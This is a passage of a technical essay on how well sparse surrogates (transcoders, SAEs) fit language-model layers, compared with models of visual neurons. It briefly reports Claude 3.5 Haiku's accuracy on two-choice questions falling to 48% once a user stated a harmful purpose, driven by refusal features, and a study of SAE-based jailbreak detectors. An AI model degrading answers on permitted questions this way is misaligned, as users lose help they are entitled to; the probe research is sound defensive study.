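Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked for transcoder features that read and write nearly the same directions as a single neuron. Across 13 publicly available transcoders, such features made up a minority of the dictionary but accounted for about half or more of the activity in late layers. These features were also the most reproducible. When the researchers trained a transcoder with about 32,000 features twice from different random starting points, about 9,800 features appeared both times, and 7,600 of those matched single neurons.

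Superposition is thus a weaker reason to use transcoders in late layers than most researchers had assumed, but it remains a good reason to use them for rare and specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and chose the transcoder feature that best detected each one. The text that most strongly activated the feature contained the phrase in 76% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons.

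Anthropic's interpretability team now gives less priority to decomposing models completely. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has turned towards work likely to help AI safety within 18 months, partly because it increasingly has to investigate misbehaviour by deployed models.

### Counterparts in neuroscience

Each kind of surrogate has a rough counterpart among the models of visual neurons.

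| Surrogate | Input | Target | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Activations at one point in the network | The same activations | Sparse coding, applied to neural activity instead of images |
| Per-layer transcoder | The input to one MLP | The output of that MLP | Fitting one stage from the stage before it, such as MT from V1 |
| Long-range decoders of a CLT | The residual stream at an early layer | MLP outputs many layers later | Fitting a deep neuron from an early stage, such as V4 from the image |

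Rust and colleagues' success in modeling MT is an encouraging precedent for per-layer transcoders. The failures to model areas beyond V1 are relevant mainly to a cross-layer transcoder's long-range decoders, which skip layers much as the V4 models skipped stages of visual processing.

Even for a CLT, that record does not necessarily imply a large error in late layers. A CLT reconstructs a late MLP's output by summing contributions from features in every layer up to that one. If the early features predict the output badly, training can rely on the late ones instead, and the CLT will behave more like a set of per-layer transcoders. The failure would then appear as weak long-range decoders rather than a high FVU. However, the penalty discourages this, because it is lower for one feature that serves many layers than for several features that serve one layer each.

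### Differences between a network and a brain

The surrogates have several advantages over models of visual neurons. One is that their data has no measurement noise, which makes the pattern easier to learn. It also means that all of the 21.7% error on Claude 3.5 Haiku is a real failure of the surrogate.

Information also flows in one direction while the model computes a token. An MLP's output depends entirely on the vector it receives, and a per-layer transcoder receives the same vector. A V1 model based on the image, by contrast, leaves out the input that V1 cells get from other cortical cells. This difference is a strong reason to expect per-layer transcoders to do better than models of cortex did.

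Researchers can collect almost unlimited data from a language model. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay on why artificial networks are easier to study than brains, points out that they can also return later to exactly the same neurons. Ameisen and colleagues trained their largest CLT for the 18-layer model on about 3 billion tokens, while the AlexNet-based models of V4 had at most 24,000 measurements per neuron. With 88 of the CLT's 10 million features active at a time, the average feature would be active about 26,000 times. More data should allow much richer surrogates, as it did for Du and colleagues in V1. But rare features get far fewer examples than the average, and adding ordinary text to the training data will not teach a surrogate how the model handles a scrambled request for malware.

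Known weights and exact interventions help mainly with checking a surrogate. A transcoder learns from the MLP's inputs and outputs, so knowing the weights does not directly improve its fit. It does allow comparisons like Shabalin and Piotrowski's, which took a moment's computation for each feature. Freeman and colleagues had to use the anatomy of bipolar cells to ask a similar question about their subunits. Researchers can also change any activation by an exact amount and see whether the surrogate predicts the effect. Both advantages should make errors easier to find than in a brain, but they do not make late layers simpler.

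The residual stream has no clear equivalent in the visual system. A concept present at layer 5 of a language model may still be present in much the same form at layer 25, whereas V4 does not receive the original image with the outputs of V1 and V2 added to it. This persistence should help long-range decoders, which only have to learn what later MLPs do with a concept that has not changed much.

The evidence for such persistence is mixed. Lawson and colleagues trained a single SAE on the residual streams of all the layers of a model at once. The vectors in adjacent layers were fairly similar, and more so in larger models, so they expected features to switch on at one layer and stay on. Over many tokens, features did appear at several layers, but on any one token a feature was often active at only one layer, which varied from token to token. One reason may be that the SAE allowed only 32 active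 features per vector, so a concept could drop out because others had become stronger. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that most features persist.

Attention is the most serious difference that counts against cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). A CLT feature at layer 3 reads only one token's vector at that layer. If attention brings in information from another token at layer 10, the feature has no access to it, and no decoder can make up for that. A model of a V4 neuron, by contrast, starts with the whole image or a large part of it. Long-range decoders should therefore do badly wherever late computation depends on information that arrives late, even if the computation is simple.

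Attention also limits what a good fit can explain. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt". The attribution graph traces the model's answer, "Sally", to the earlier "Sally", but does not show that the model attended to that name because it also followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph likewise does not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

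Researchers have made some progress on explaining attention. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48% when the user first stated a harmful purpose. The researchers found that features for detecting harm and features for refusing combined to reduce the model's attention to the correct answer, and suppressing one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) goes further by replacing a chess model's attention blocks with sparse surrogates too. Its surrogates explained over 60% of the variance in every block. These methods could make the explanations more complete, but they do not give a CLT's early features access to information that arrives later.

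Finally, a model of a V4 neuron predicts a single number, while a transcoder must predict thousands of numbers at once from one small set of active features. Du and colleagues' V1 network needed about ten times as many second-layer features for all the mouse neurons together as for an average neuron alone, which suggests how much harder the transcoder's task is. This difference favours large dictionaries and counts against surrogates that allow very few active features.

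The score is also less informative when the surrogate predicts a vector, because the FVU gives most weight to the directions in which the output varies most. A surrogate can therefore score well and still miss a small or rare component that determines the next token. Ameisen and colleagues average their figures over layers, so an average error of 11.5% could mean an excellent fit in most layers and a poor one in a few.

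## How well sparse surrogates fit at each depth

In Qwen3-8B-Base, at least, a sparse surrogate's error rises through the first half of the model and then falls. This differs from the simplest prediction from visual neuroscience, which is that the error should rise steadily from a language model's first layer to its last.

### Error by layer in Qwen3-8B-Base

Zhuo and colleagues gave their cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) 32,768 features in each of the model's 36 layers. In one version, exactly 10 features per layer could be active on each token. Another had the same total of 360 active features, but training determined how many each layer received.

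| Layers | FVU with 10 active features per layer | Active features when layers share the total |
|---|---|---|
| First few | 5–12% | 13.8 in layer 3 |
| 15 to 19 | over 40% | about 12–14 |
| Late layers | around 25% | falling steadily |
| 36 (last) | under 4% | 0.9 |

The shared total mostly went to the layers that had been hardest to fit. From layer 5 to layer 27, the number of features a layer received correlated at 0.85 with its FVU in the fixed version. The extra features lowered the FVU of layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

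Larger surrogates would also fit better, but the improvement would be slow. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of active features lowers the average FVU by about 9%, and doubling the dictionary size lowers it by about 11%. At that rate, halving the error would take about 200 times as many active features. This is a rough extrapolation, because they tested only 5 to 20 active features per layer.

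The low error in late layers is harder to interpret, because a CLT can use features from every earlier layer to reconstruct them. With 10 active features per layer, it can use 10 features to reconstruct layer 1, 170 for layer 17 and 360 for layer 36. These extra features could explain much of the fall in error after the middle layers, but they cannot explain the rise before it, since the reconstruction of layer 17 can already use far more features than that of layer 1.

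The version with a shared total used an average of less than one of layer 36's own features per token, yet no layer's FVU was more than 2.2 points higher than in the fixed version. Features from earlier layers were therefore nearly enough to reconstruct the last MLP's output. Zhuo and colleagues compared only different kinds of CLT, so they did not measure how well per-layer transcoders would fit the same late layers.

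### The same peak in an image model

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* reports a similar pattern in CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. The best CLT for a 12-layer version explained at least 96% of the variance in the first and last layers, but only about 86% around layers 8 to 10. The errors are smaller than in Qwen3-8B-Base, probably in part because this CLT could use 128 active features per layer to reconstruct much shorter vectors.

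Features from earlier layers probably mattered less here. CLIP cuts an image into patches and represents each with a token, plus a class token that gathers information about the whole image. For the patch tokens, each layer's reconstruction came mainly from that layer's own features. The scores average over all tokens, nearly all of which are patch tokens, so the profile should resemble one from per-layer transcoders.

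The CLT's excellent fit in the last layer is less informative than it looks, because the score mostly measures how well the CLT reproduces outputs that the model never uses. CLIP takes its final description of the image from the class token alone, so the last MLP's outputs for the patches don't affect it.

### Why the middle layers are hardest to fit

The middle layers probably don't compute anything too complicated for a surrogate with a single hidden layer, because an MLP has only one itself. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained ordinary MLPs to imitate an MLP from the middle of Gemma 3 4B. A copy with the same number of neurons left 2.3% of the variance unexplained, and one with an eighth as many left 15%. Unlike a transcoder, these copies could use all their neurons on every token.

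The result comes from a different model, but it suggests that the difficulty is in describing a middle layer's output with only a few active features. The models that failed in V4 instead had too few nonlinear steps between the image and the neuron.

Middle layers may need more features at once because they are far from both the input and the output vocabulary. Much of a token's vector identifies the token itself in early layers and the likely next token in late layers. A sparse dictionary can represent both fairly well with separate features for common words.

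Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They studied SAE features that respond to a single word and its variants. In GPT-2 Small, 91% of these features were in the first layer. They also subtracted such features' contributions from the residual stream and measured how much the model's score for the word changed. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting features this way in the last quarter of the layers lowered the score 13 or 30 times as much as in the first quarter, depending on which of two SAE families they used.

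Late features thus affect the choice of the next word more directly, although part of the difference may arise because fewer layers remain to compensate for a late deletion. The correlation between depth and damage also varied by SAE family. On the same model, it was 0.97 for one family and 0.70 for the other.

CLIP's image model has no vocabulary and shows a similar peak, so distance from a vocabulary cannot be the whole explanation. A broader explanation would be that the first layers are close to the form of the input and the last layers are close to the form of the output.

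Context mixing could also explain the rise. Attention keeps adding information from other tokens, so a middle MLP has to respond to a word in combination with much of what came before it, and there are far more combinations than words. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that most of this mixing happens early. They skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time on the earlier part of a text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the model's second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the end.

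But context remains in the residual stream after the middle of the model, so the error would stay high if mixing were its only cause, and something else must explain the fall.

### Whether late layers do less

Csordás and colleagues also measured how much each layer adds to the residual stream relative to what is already there. The additions were fairly steady through the first half of the layers and dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention. This drop alone cannot lower the FVU, because a smaller output also has a smaller variance, which is the FVU's denominator.

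The direction of the additions is more relevant. Through much of the first half, they pointed partly against the existing vector, which suggests the layers were removing information. Around the middle, they began to point along it, which suggests the layers were strengthening it. Strengthening a direction is easy for a sparse surrogate, which needs only a feature that reads the direction and writes it back. A CLT can do the same with a feature from an earlier layer.

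When Csordás and colleagues applied the model's output step to the vectors at intermediate layers, the resulting predictions also began to approach the model's final predictions around the middle layers. They conclude that the second half of the layers mainly refines the probabilities for the next token. They made most of these measurements on only ten school-level maths problems, but repeated the main measurements on other Llama and Qwen models.

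Late layers are still important to the model. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers from Qwen3-8B, a further-trained version of the model Zhuo and colleagues used. Only the first few layers mattered much when they scored multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the answers. But when the model had to write out solutions to maths problems, removing certain layers cut accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. One of those layers was the last, which has the lowest FVU in the table.

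The last layer could be doing a simple job that the model cannot do without, rather than difficult reasoning. A written solution needs many correct tokens in a row, so if removing a layer spoiled just 1% of tokens, a 100-token solution would stay intact only 37% of the time. Csordás and colleagues also found that late layers matter about as much as early ones for the current prediction.

The error probably falls both because late layers do simpler computations and because earlier features help fit them. Training per-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base with the same number of active features would show how much each factor contributes. If the error still fell after layer 19, the late MLPs would have to be easier to describe sparsely.

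The forecast of steadily rising error rested on the assumption that late layers hold the results of long chains of computation. Csordás and colleagues found little sign of such chains. Neither questions that required more steps of reasoning nor harder maths problems made the model rely more on later layers. They also predicted the activations of a deep Qwen model from those of a shallower one, using a separate linear map for each pair of layers. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, as if the deeper model spread similar work over more layers.

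If that is right, the last layers of a language model are a poor analogue of IT, where neurons respond to more complicated shapes than those in earlier areas. It may not be true of every transformer, since small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths used more of their depth for later steps.

### Late features that match single neurons

Late layers may also be easier to fit because their neurons already work fairly well as sparse features. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features match single neurons, and this holds mainly in the later parts of models.

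To look for matches, they first had to work out which direction a neuron reads. In the gated MLPs of current models, a neuron's output is the product of two numbers:

$$a = \sigma(g)\,u, \qquad g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x, \qquad u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$$

When *g* is large and positive, $\sigma(g)$ is close to *g*, so *a* is close to *gu*. The change in *x* that raises *a* fastest is then along

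$$u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}}$$

This direction is proportional to $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ if *g* and *u* are both 3, and to $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ if *g* is 3 and *u* is −3. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for positive outputs and one for negative.

A transcoder feature counts as matching a neuron if its read and write directions each have a cosine similarity above a threshold with the neuron's corresponding direction. The threshold was 0.6 in some analyses and 0.7 in others. This is a demanding test, because the cosine similarity of two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's residual stream typically has a magnitude of about 0.02.

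Matching features account for so much of the activity because, on average, they are active more than ten times as often as other features. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they make up 9% of one transcoder's dictionary but 64% of its activity. In the first layers, their share of the activity is close to zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may respond to more unrelated things than later ones do, which would make them less useful to a sparse surrogate.

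Averaged over the second half of each model, matching features made up 14% to 59% of the activity across the 13 transcoders, so the figure of over half does not apply to every model. For two of the transcoders, the share was lower in the second half than in the first. At two-thirds depth in the Gemma 3 family, the share tends to grow with model size, from 58% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest.

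When the dictionary grew from about 32,000 features to a million, the number that reappeared in a second training run rose only from 9,800 to 22,000. The layer has 20,480 units if we count each neuron twice.

The training recipe affects this result. With JumpReLU instead of TopK and a dictionary of 262,000 features, about 67,000 features appeared in both runs, but only about 13,000 features matched neurons. Many features without a matching neuron were therefore also reproducible, and Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for them.

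### Fitting the outputs but not the response to changes

A surrogate can reproduce an MLP's outputs without responding to changes in the input as the MLP does. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested for this by comparing the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder, which are tables of how much each output number would change if each input number changed slightly. They computed both tables on the same token and measured the cosine similarity between them.

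In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3. Keeping only the features that matched neurons gave the same result, while keeping only the others gave about 0.05. Other layers gave similar results. A feature that correctly combined the effects of several neurons should also have contributed to the similarity, so the low figure is evidence that the other features don't do this, not just a result of comparing them with neurons.

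A surrogate can fit well and still have the wrong Jacobian. Suppose the true output is *y* = $x_1$, and a second input $x_2$ has the same variance as $x_1$ and a correlation of 0.9 with it. A surrogate that uses only $x_2$ can predict 0.9$x_2$, which explains 81% of the variance. But its Jacobian is (0, 0.9) and the true one is (1, 0), so their cosine similarity is zero. If a researcher changed $x_1$ alone, the surrogate would predict no change in *y*, when *y* would change by the same amount as $x_1$. Correlated pixels cause the same problem when neuroscientists estimate a receptive field from photographs.

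FVU is also a poor guide to how well a surrogate preserves the model's behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski's surrogate made of neurons had a higher FVU than transcoders but disturbed the next-token probabilities less. Adding more trained terms to it lowered the FVU but brought the probabilities no closer to the original model's. A lower FVU in one layer than in another is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate has captured more of what matters there.

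The importance of neurons in late layers is a little surprising given earlier work. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2 XL. They scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activity on other text. Scores tended to be lower in later layers, which was closer to the forecast from neuroscience.

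Both findings can be true, because a feature can match a neuron exactly even if nobody can describe what the neuron responds to. Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked only at strong activations, and an explanation of all of a neuron's activity has to cover the weaker ones too. In a test where a language model had to tell neurons apart using examples of text, neurons in layer 22 did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from their strongest activations. They did noticeably worse when the examples covered the full range.

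### Linear predictions for small changes

A much simpler surrogate can work at every depth if it only has to predict the effect of small changes on one prompt at a time. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (Nettasinghe and Joseph, 2026) approximates GPT-2-large with a linear model that tracks 32 numbers per layer.

They started with a concept such as toxicity and took the difference between the average vectors for toxic and non-toxic text at each layer. Adding a little of this difference to the last token's vector pushes the model towards the concept. They wanted to predict how a push at any layer would change the concept's strength after the last layer. The surrogate is

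$$r_{\ell+1} = A_\ell\, r_\ell + B_\ell\, u_\ell$$

where $u_\ell$ is the size of the push at layer $\ell$ and $r_\ell$ holds the 32 numbers that describe its effect so far. The matrices $A_\ell$ and $B_\ell$ come from the model's own Jacobians on that prompt, reduced to 32 directions. Multiplying them together from one layer to the end gives the predicted effect of a push at that layer. For instance, if there were only one direction and every layer multiplied the push by 1.1, a push ten layers from the end would finish 2.6 times as large.

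Nettasinghe and Joseph then made the pushes in the real model on different prompts and compared the average effect at each layer with the prediction. Across ten tasks, the rank correlation was at least 0.99 in GPT-2-large and averaged 0.77 and 0.81 in the two smaller models of the family. They also used the surrogate to spread a push over several layers, which usually took two to five times less energy than pushing equally at every layer.

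These results are good evidence that the remaining layers respond to small pushes in an orderly way, but weak evidence about how hard a layer is to explain, because almost any smooth function is nearly linear for small enough changes. Keeping 32 directions is also less restrictive than it sounds, because GPT-2-large has 36 layers and so each concept has at most 36 different pushes to track, although each push spreads differently on different prompts.

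The linear surrogate also uses new matrices for each prompt, whereas a transcoder uses the same features for all text. The linear surrogate can therefore succeed in middle layers where the transcoder has a high FVU, if those layers behave simply on any single prompt but differently across prompts. Fitting V4 models was difficult for a similar reason, because one set of weights had to predict a neuron's response to every image.

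### What a low error in late layers leaves out

Suppose a feature in the last layer becomes active whenever the model is about to produce the name "Sally", and writes in a direction that makes "Sally" more likely. This feature could reconstruct the last MLP's output almost perfectly, but we would learn from it only that the model was already about to give that answer. Earlier layers computed the right name, and the feature received the result as part of its input.

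In their deletion experiments, Cho and colleagues found that removing features in early layers caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in later layers as removing features in late layers. Much of that difference may be due to the number of layers that follow, since a feature in the first quarter of a 26-layer model has roughly seven times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter. Even so, an early change can alter the inputs to many later MLPs, and a surrogate for a late MLP takes its input as given.

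A CLT is meant to address this by connecting late features to earlier ones, but its long-range connections may be its least reliable part. In two open CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the features that wrote most to later layers were the least likely to read the same direction as a neuron. They take this as preliminary evidence that the connections do not reflect the model's real computation, but a feature that correctly combined neurons from several layers would not have to match any one of them.

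Zhuo and colleagues used attribution graphs for 100 prompts to measure how much of the path to an answer the features explain. They computed two scores. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that comes from features or tokens rather than error terms, averaged over the graph with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the answer that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error term.

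Their best CLT scored 0.90 on completeness and 0.62 on replacement. The replacement score is lower because small gaps add up along a path. If each step is 90% explained, a path of five steps is only 59% explained. A researcher could therefore account for nearly all of the direct input to a late feature, while more than a third of the influence on the answer still couldn't be traced back to the prompt.

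The middle layers probably account for much of the gap. When Zhuo and colleagues let the layers share their active features, the fit improved in the middle layers and worsened slightly in the last nine. The average FVU fell by only about half a percentage point, but the replacement score rose from 0.58 to 0.62.

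## When a close fit misses the mechanism

Researchers can check whether a surrogate takes the same steps as a network only if they know those steps, and for a language model they usually don't. Lange and colleagues avoided this problem by building a toy network by hand, so they knew its steps. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) matched every output of this network but skipped one of its two steps.

### The toy network worked by hand

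The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \max(a - b - 1,\ 0), \qquad f = \max(b - a - 1,\ 0)$$

$$g = \max(c - d - 1,\ 0), \qquad h = \max(d - c - 1,\ 0)$$

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1 and the other is 0. If a and b match, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron, which combines the results:

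$$i = \max(e + f + g + h - 1,\ 0)$$

Suppose a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1. Then e and h are 1, f and g are 0, and i = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which means true. If d changes to −1, h and i both drop to 0.

A CLT can give the same answers without the second step. Consider a first-layer feature that reads the four inputs directly:

$$z = \max(a - b - c + d - 3,\ 0)$$

This feature is 1 for the input above and 0 for the other 15 possible inputs. One of its decoders can write e = 1 and h = 1 to the first MLP's output, and another can write i = 1 to the second MLP's output. Three more features like it cover the other three inputs for which the answer is true. Together, the four features form a lookup table that gives the right value of i for every input.

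The CLT that Lange and colleagues trained did something similar. It had 32 features available in each layer but used only eight in the first and none in the second. Four of the eight responded to the four true combinations. The other four detected when one of the XORs was false and cancelled any unwanted contributions. Per-layer transcoders also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but the second layer's transcoder read only e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does, even though a, b, c and d were still in the residual stream and it could have read those instead.

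The difference matters when someone intervenes on the network. If we set e to 0 after the first layer for the input above, the real network gives i = 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The CLT still predicts i = 1, because it calculates i without using e.

The network and the table can also give different outputs for inputs outside the original 16. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the network has e = 2, so i = 1. All four features of the handwritten table stay at 0, so the table predicts i = 0. Testing new inputs can therefore expose a wrong mechanism, but it can't confirm that a mechanism is right, because different mechanisms can give the same output for every input. For example, repeated addition and long multiplication give the same product for any two whole numbers.

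### How the shortcut grows

With k XORs, the two-step circuit needs two neurons for each XOR and one to combine them, or 2k + 1 neurons. A table of this kind needs $2^k$ entries for the true cases, because each XOR can be true in two ways. The table has 4 entries and the circuit 5 neurons when there are two XORs, but with ten XORs the table grows to 1,024 entries and the circuit to only 21 neurons.

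This is not a lower bound for all shallow networks. Let $s_j$ be half the sum of the two inputs to XOR number *j*, so that it is 0 if they differ and 1 or −1 if they match. Then

$$L = s_1 + 3s_2 + 9s_3 + \cdots + 3^{k-1}s_k$$

is zero only if every XOR is true, and three neurons in one layer can detect that:

$$\max(L + 1,\ 0) - 2\max(L,\ 0) + \max(L - 1,\ 0)$$

This equals 1 if *L* is 0 and 0 if *L* is any other whole number. For 20 XORs, though, the largest weight is over a billion and huge outputs have to cancel exactly, so training is more likely to find a table. Pitkow and Meister pointed out the same weakness in wide, shallow models of sensory neurons.

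### Why the loss rewards it

The sparsity penalty applies only to active features, regardless of the dictionary's size. For a true input with ten XORs, a CLT that followed the two-step circuit neuron by neuron would have 11 active features. A CLT that used the table would have only one, however many entries the table contained. Only the size of the dictionary limits how much a CLT can use such tables, so it probably has room for many small tables but few large ones.

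Extra decoders also add little to the penalty, because the length of a feature's joined decoder vectors grows only with the square root of their number. A feature with four decoders of length 1 has a joint length of 2, whereas four separate features would have a total length of 4. For strongly active features, the tanh in the penalty widens this gap, so one feature with four decoders incurs only about a quarter of the penalty of four separate features. A TopK CLT limits only the number of active features, so a feature can have more decoders without counting more toward that limit.

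Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing each decoder separately, or letting a feature write only to the next few layers. The second option would also save compute. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of decoders from 3,240 to about 400, but a feature could still skip steps within those five layers. Lange and colleagues had not tested either remedy.

### Signs of shortcuts in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B

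Lange and colleagues next looked for signs of the same problem in language models. They trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the number was similar across layers in the per-layer transcoders. They trained the per-layer transcoders together on a single summed loss, so joint training alone does not explain the difference.

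For Gemma 2 2B, they used existing transcoders and built attribution graphs for several dozen prompts. With the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), nearly all the direct contributions to the predicted token came from features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contributions accumulated fairly evenly across the layers. This comparison is weaker because different groups trained the two kinds of transcoder, so other differences between them could have affected the result.

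The pattern may also depend on how the CLT is trained. Zhuo and colleagues' CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base could distribute its active features freely among the layers, and its middle layers had about as many active features as its early ones.

The most concrete example is a passage from the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer transcoders pointed to two groups of features. One promoted forms of the word "sell", and the other responded to lists of present-tense verbs and promoted more of them. On that reading, the model combines ordinary grammar with a little memorized text.

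The grammar features seem to be real. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to these features in the CLT, whose graph connected the answer mainly to features in the first two layers, as if the model had memorized the whole passage.

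Lange and colleagues caution that nobody knows how Gemma 2 2B completes the licence, so the CLT could be right and the intermediate steps could be artifacts of the per-layer transcoders. The toy network also has no attention and only 16 inputs, and shortcuts may be impractical in a model with far more inputs. The loss can clearly reward a wrong mechanism, but how often this happens in language models is still unknown.

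### The case for cross-layer transcoders

The long-range decoders that enable shortcuts also make CLTs useful. They let a CLT merge repeated features, so the graph is easier to read and a researcher is less likely to lose track of a long path because one step is missing.

Ameisen and colleagues give figures that favour CLTs, but each comes from a single example prompt:

| Measure | CLT | Per-layer transcoders | Example |
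|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 | Analogy about capital cities |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 | A different prompt |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 | Same prompt as the completeness score |

Path length is the average number of steps from the prompt to the answer, with more weight on influential paths. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) also did better on average over a larger set of prompts, and Ameisen and colleagues report that switching to them improved the graph scores more than any other change in method. With the same training compute, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about as well on others.

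The higher replacement score may come mostly from shorter paths. If each step is 80% explained, a path of 2.3 steps is about 60% explained, while at 78% per step, a path of 3.7 steps is about 40% explained. These figures are very close to the two scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt. Merging repeated features would shorten paths legitimately, but skipping a real intermediate step would also shorten them and raise the score. We therefore can't tell from the replacement score whether a CLT is faithful.

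Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case of this in their own example. In the per-layer graph, features for Copenhagen activate a feature for Denmark, and the two groups then strengthen each other over several layers. The CLT's graph does not show this mutual strengthening. If it also happens in the original model, they say, the CLT is unfaithful on this point.

### Changing the network and comparing the effects

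A more direct test is to make the same change in the surrogate and the original model and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues did this with their local replacement model, whose error terms make it match the original exactly until someone makes a change. They held attention patterns fixed in both models.

One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. With a cosine similarity of 0.8, even the best rescaling of one vector leaves 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of the other's squared length unexplained. Most of the error at that layer was therefore in the direction of the effect, not its size.

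Over further layers, the directions in the two models gradually became less similar, and the sizes could become completely wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the sizes go wrong because their replacement model holds the rescaling of its vectors fixed. Larger dictionaries fit better but were, if anything, slightly less faithful.

Per-layer transcoders did about as well as cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on direction. Their error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest versions it grew slightly faster over later layers. This is some evidence that CLTs are not much less faithful in practice, although the test measured overall agreement and could miss a skipped step that affects only a few prompts.

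The surrogate did better when used only to rank effects. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time and measured how much each removal changed later features in the original model. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences shown in the graphs. Many of their case studies used an easier test, in which they changed several related features together, tried different layers, and kept the layer with the largest effect. This test can confirm that a group of features pushes the answer in a certain direction without confirming the path from the features to the answer.

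The results of intervention tests also depend on what researchers put in place of the part they remove. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) took known circuits, made altered versions of equal size, and tested whether a standard faithfulness score was higher for the versions that better reproduced the model's behaviour on held-out examples. On a task about comparing numbers, the worse of two altered circuits scored higher 4.4% of the time when the replacement activations came from other prompts, but 53.4% of the time when the replacements were zeros, which is no better than chance.

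### A language model with a known answer

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model with sparse MLPs on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active at a time. A transcoder has the same form as these MLPs, so in principle it could recover every neuron.

A transcoder trained on the middle layer, with the right number of features and the right number active, had a normalized error of only 0.01. But the cosine similarity between each real neuron's write direction and that of the closest transcoder feature averaged only 0.709. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) did worse, with an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465.

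The gap between the excellent fit and the mediocre recovery is probably due partly to neurons that are rarely active. The error gives most weight to neurons that are often active, while the average similarity counts every neuron equally. A transcoder could therefore recover the often-active neurons well, miss many of the rarely active ones, and still have a very low error. Recovering the mechanism is harder in real language models, because nobody knows the right number of features and the true mechanism may not be sparse.

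The gap was larger in an experiment with artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated vectors from a known set of features and trained SAEs on them. They report that three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

### Surrogates on unfamiliar text

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features help detect harmful requests in new circumstances. They trained classifiers on Gemma 2 9B's activations and tested them on other datasets and on unfamiliar jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

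A plain linear classifier on the original activations was almost perfect on both the familiar and the new data. Classifiers limited to about 20 SAE features did well on the familiar data but clearly worse on the new data. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that this was not a fair test of SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not help, because a classifier that uses only a few concepts need not generalize better than one that uses many. But his objection does not apply to another of the team's results, which came from training the plain classifier on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. Using the reconstructions instead of the original activations lowered the classifier's score by 0.0018 on familiar data and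 by 0.048 on new data, about 27 times as much, because the SAE had lost information that mattered little on familiar data but more on new data.

The generalized linear model of macaque ganglion cells similarly predicted responses to noise well but failed on natural scenes, even after refitting. Smith and colleagues did the equivalent by training their SAEs further on conversations, which closed only about half the gap to the plain classifier. The parallel is imperfect because the extra training data did not consist of the new jailbreaks. The failures also differ, since the retinal model mispredicted the cells' responses, while the SAE discarded information that the network still had.

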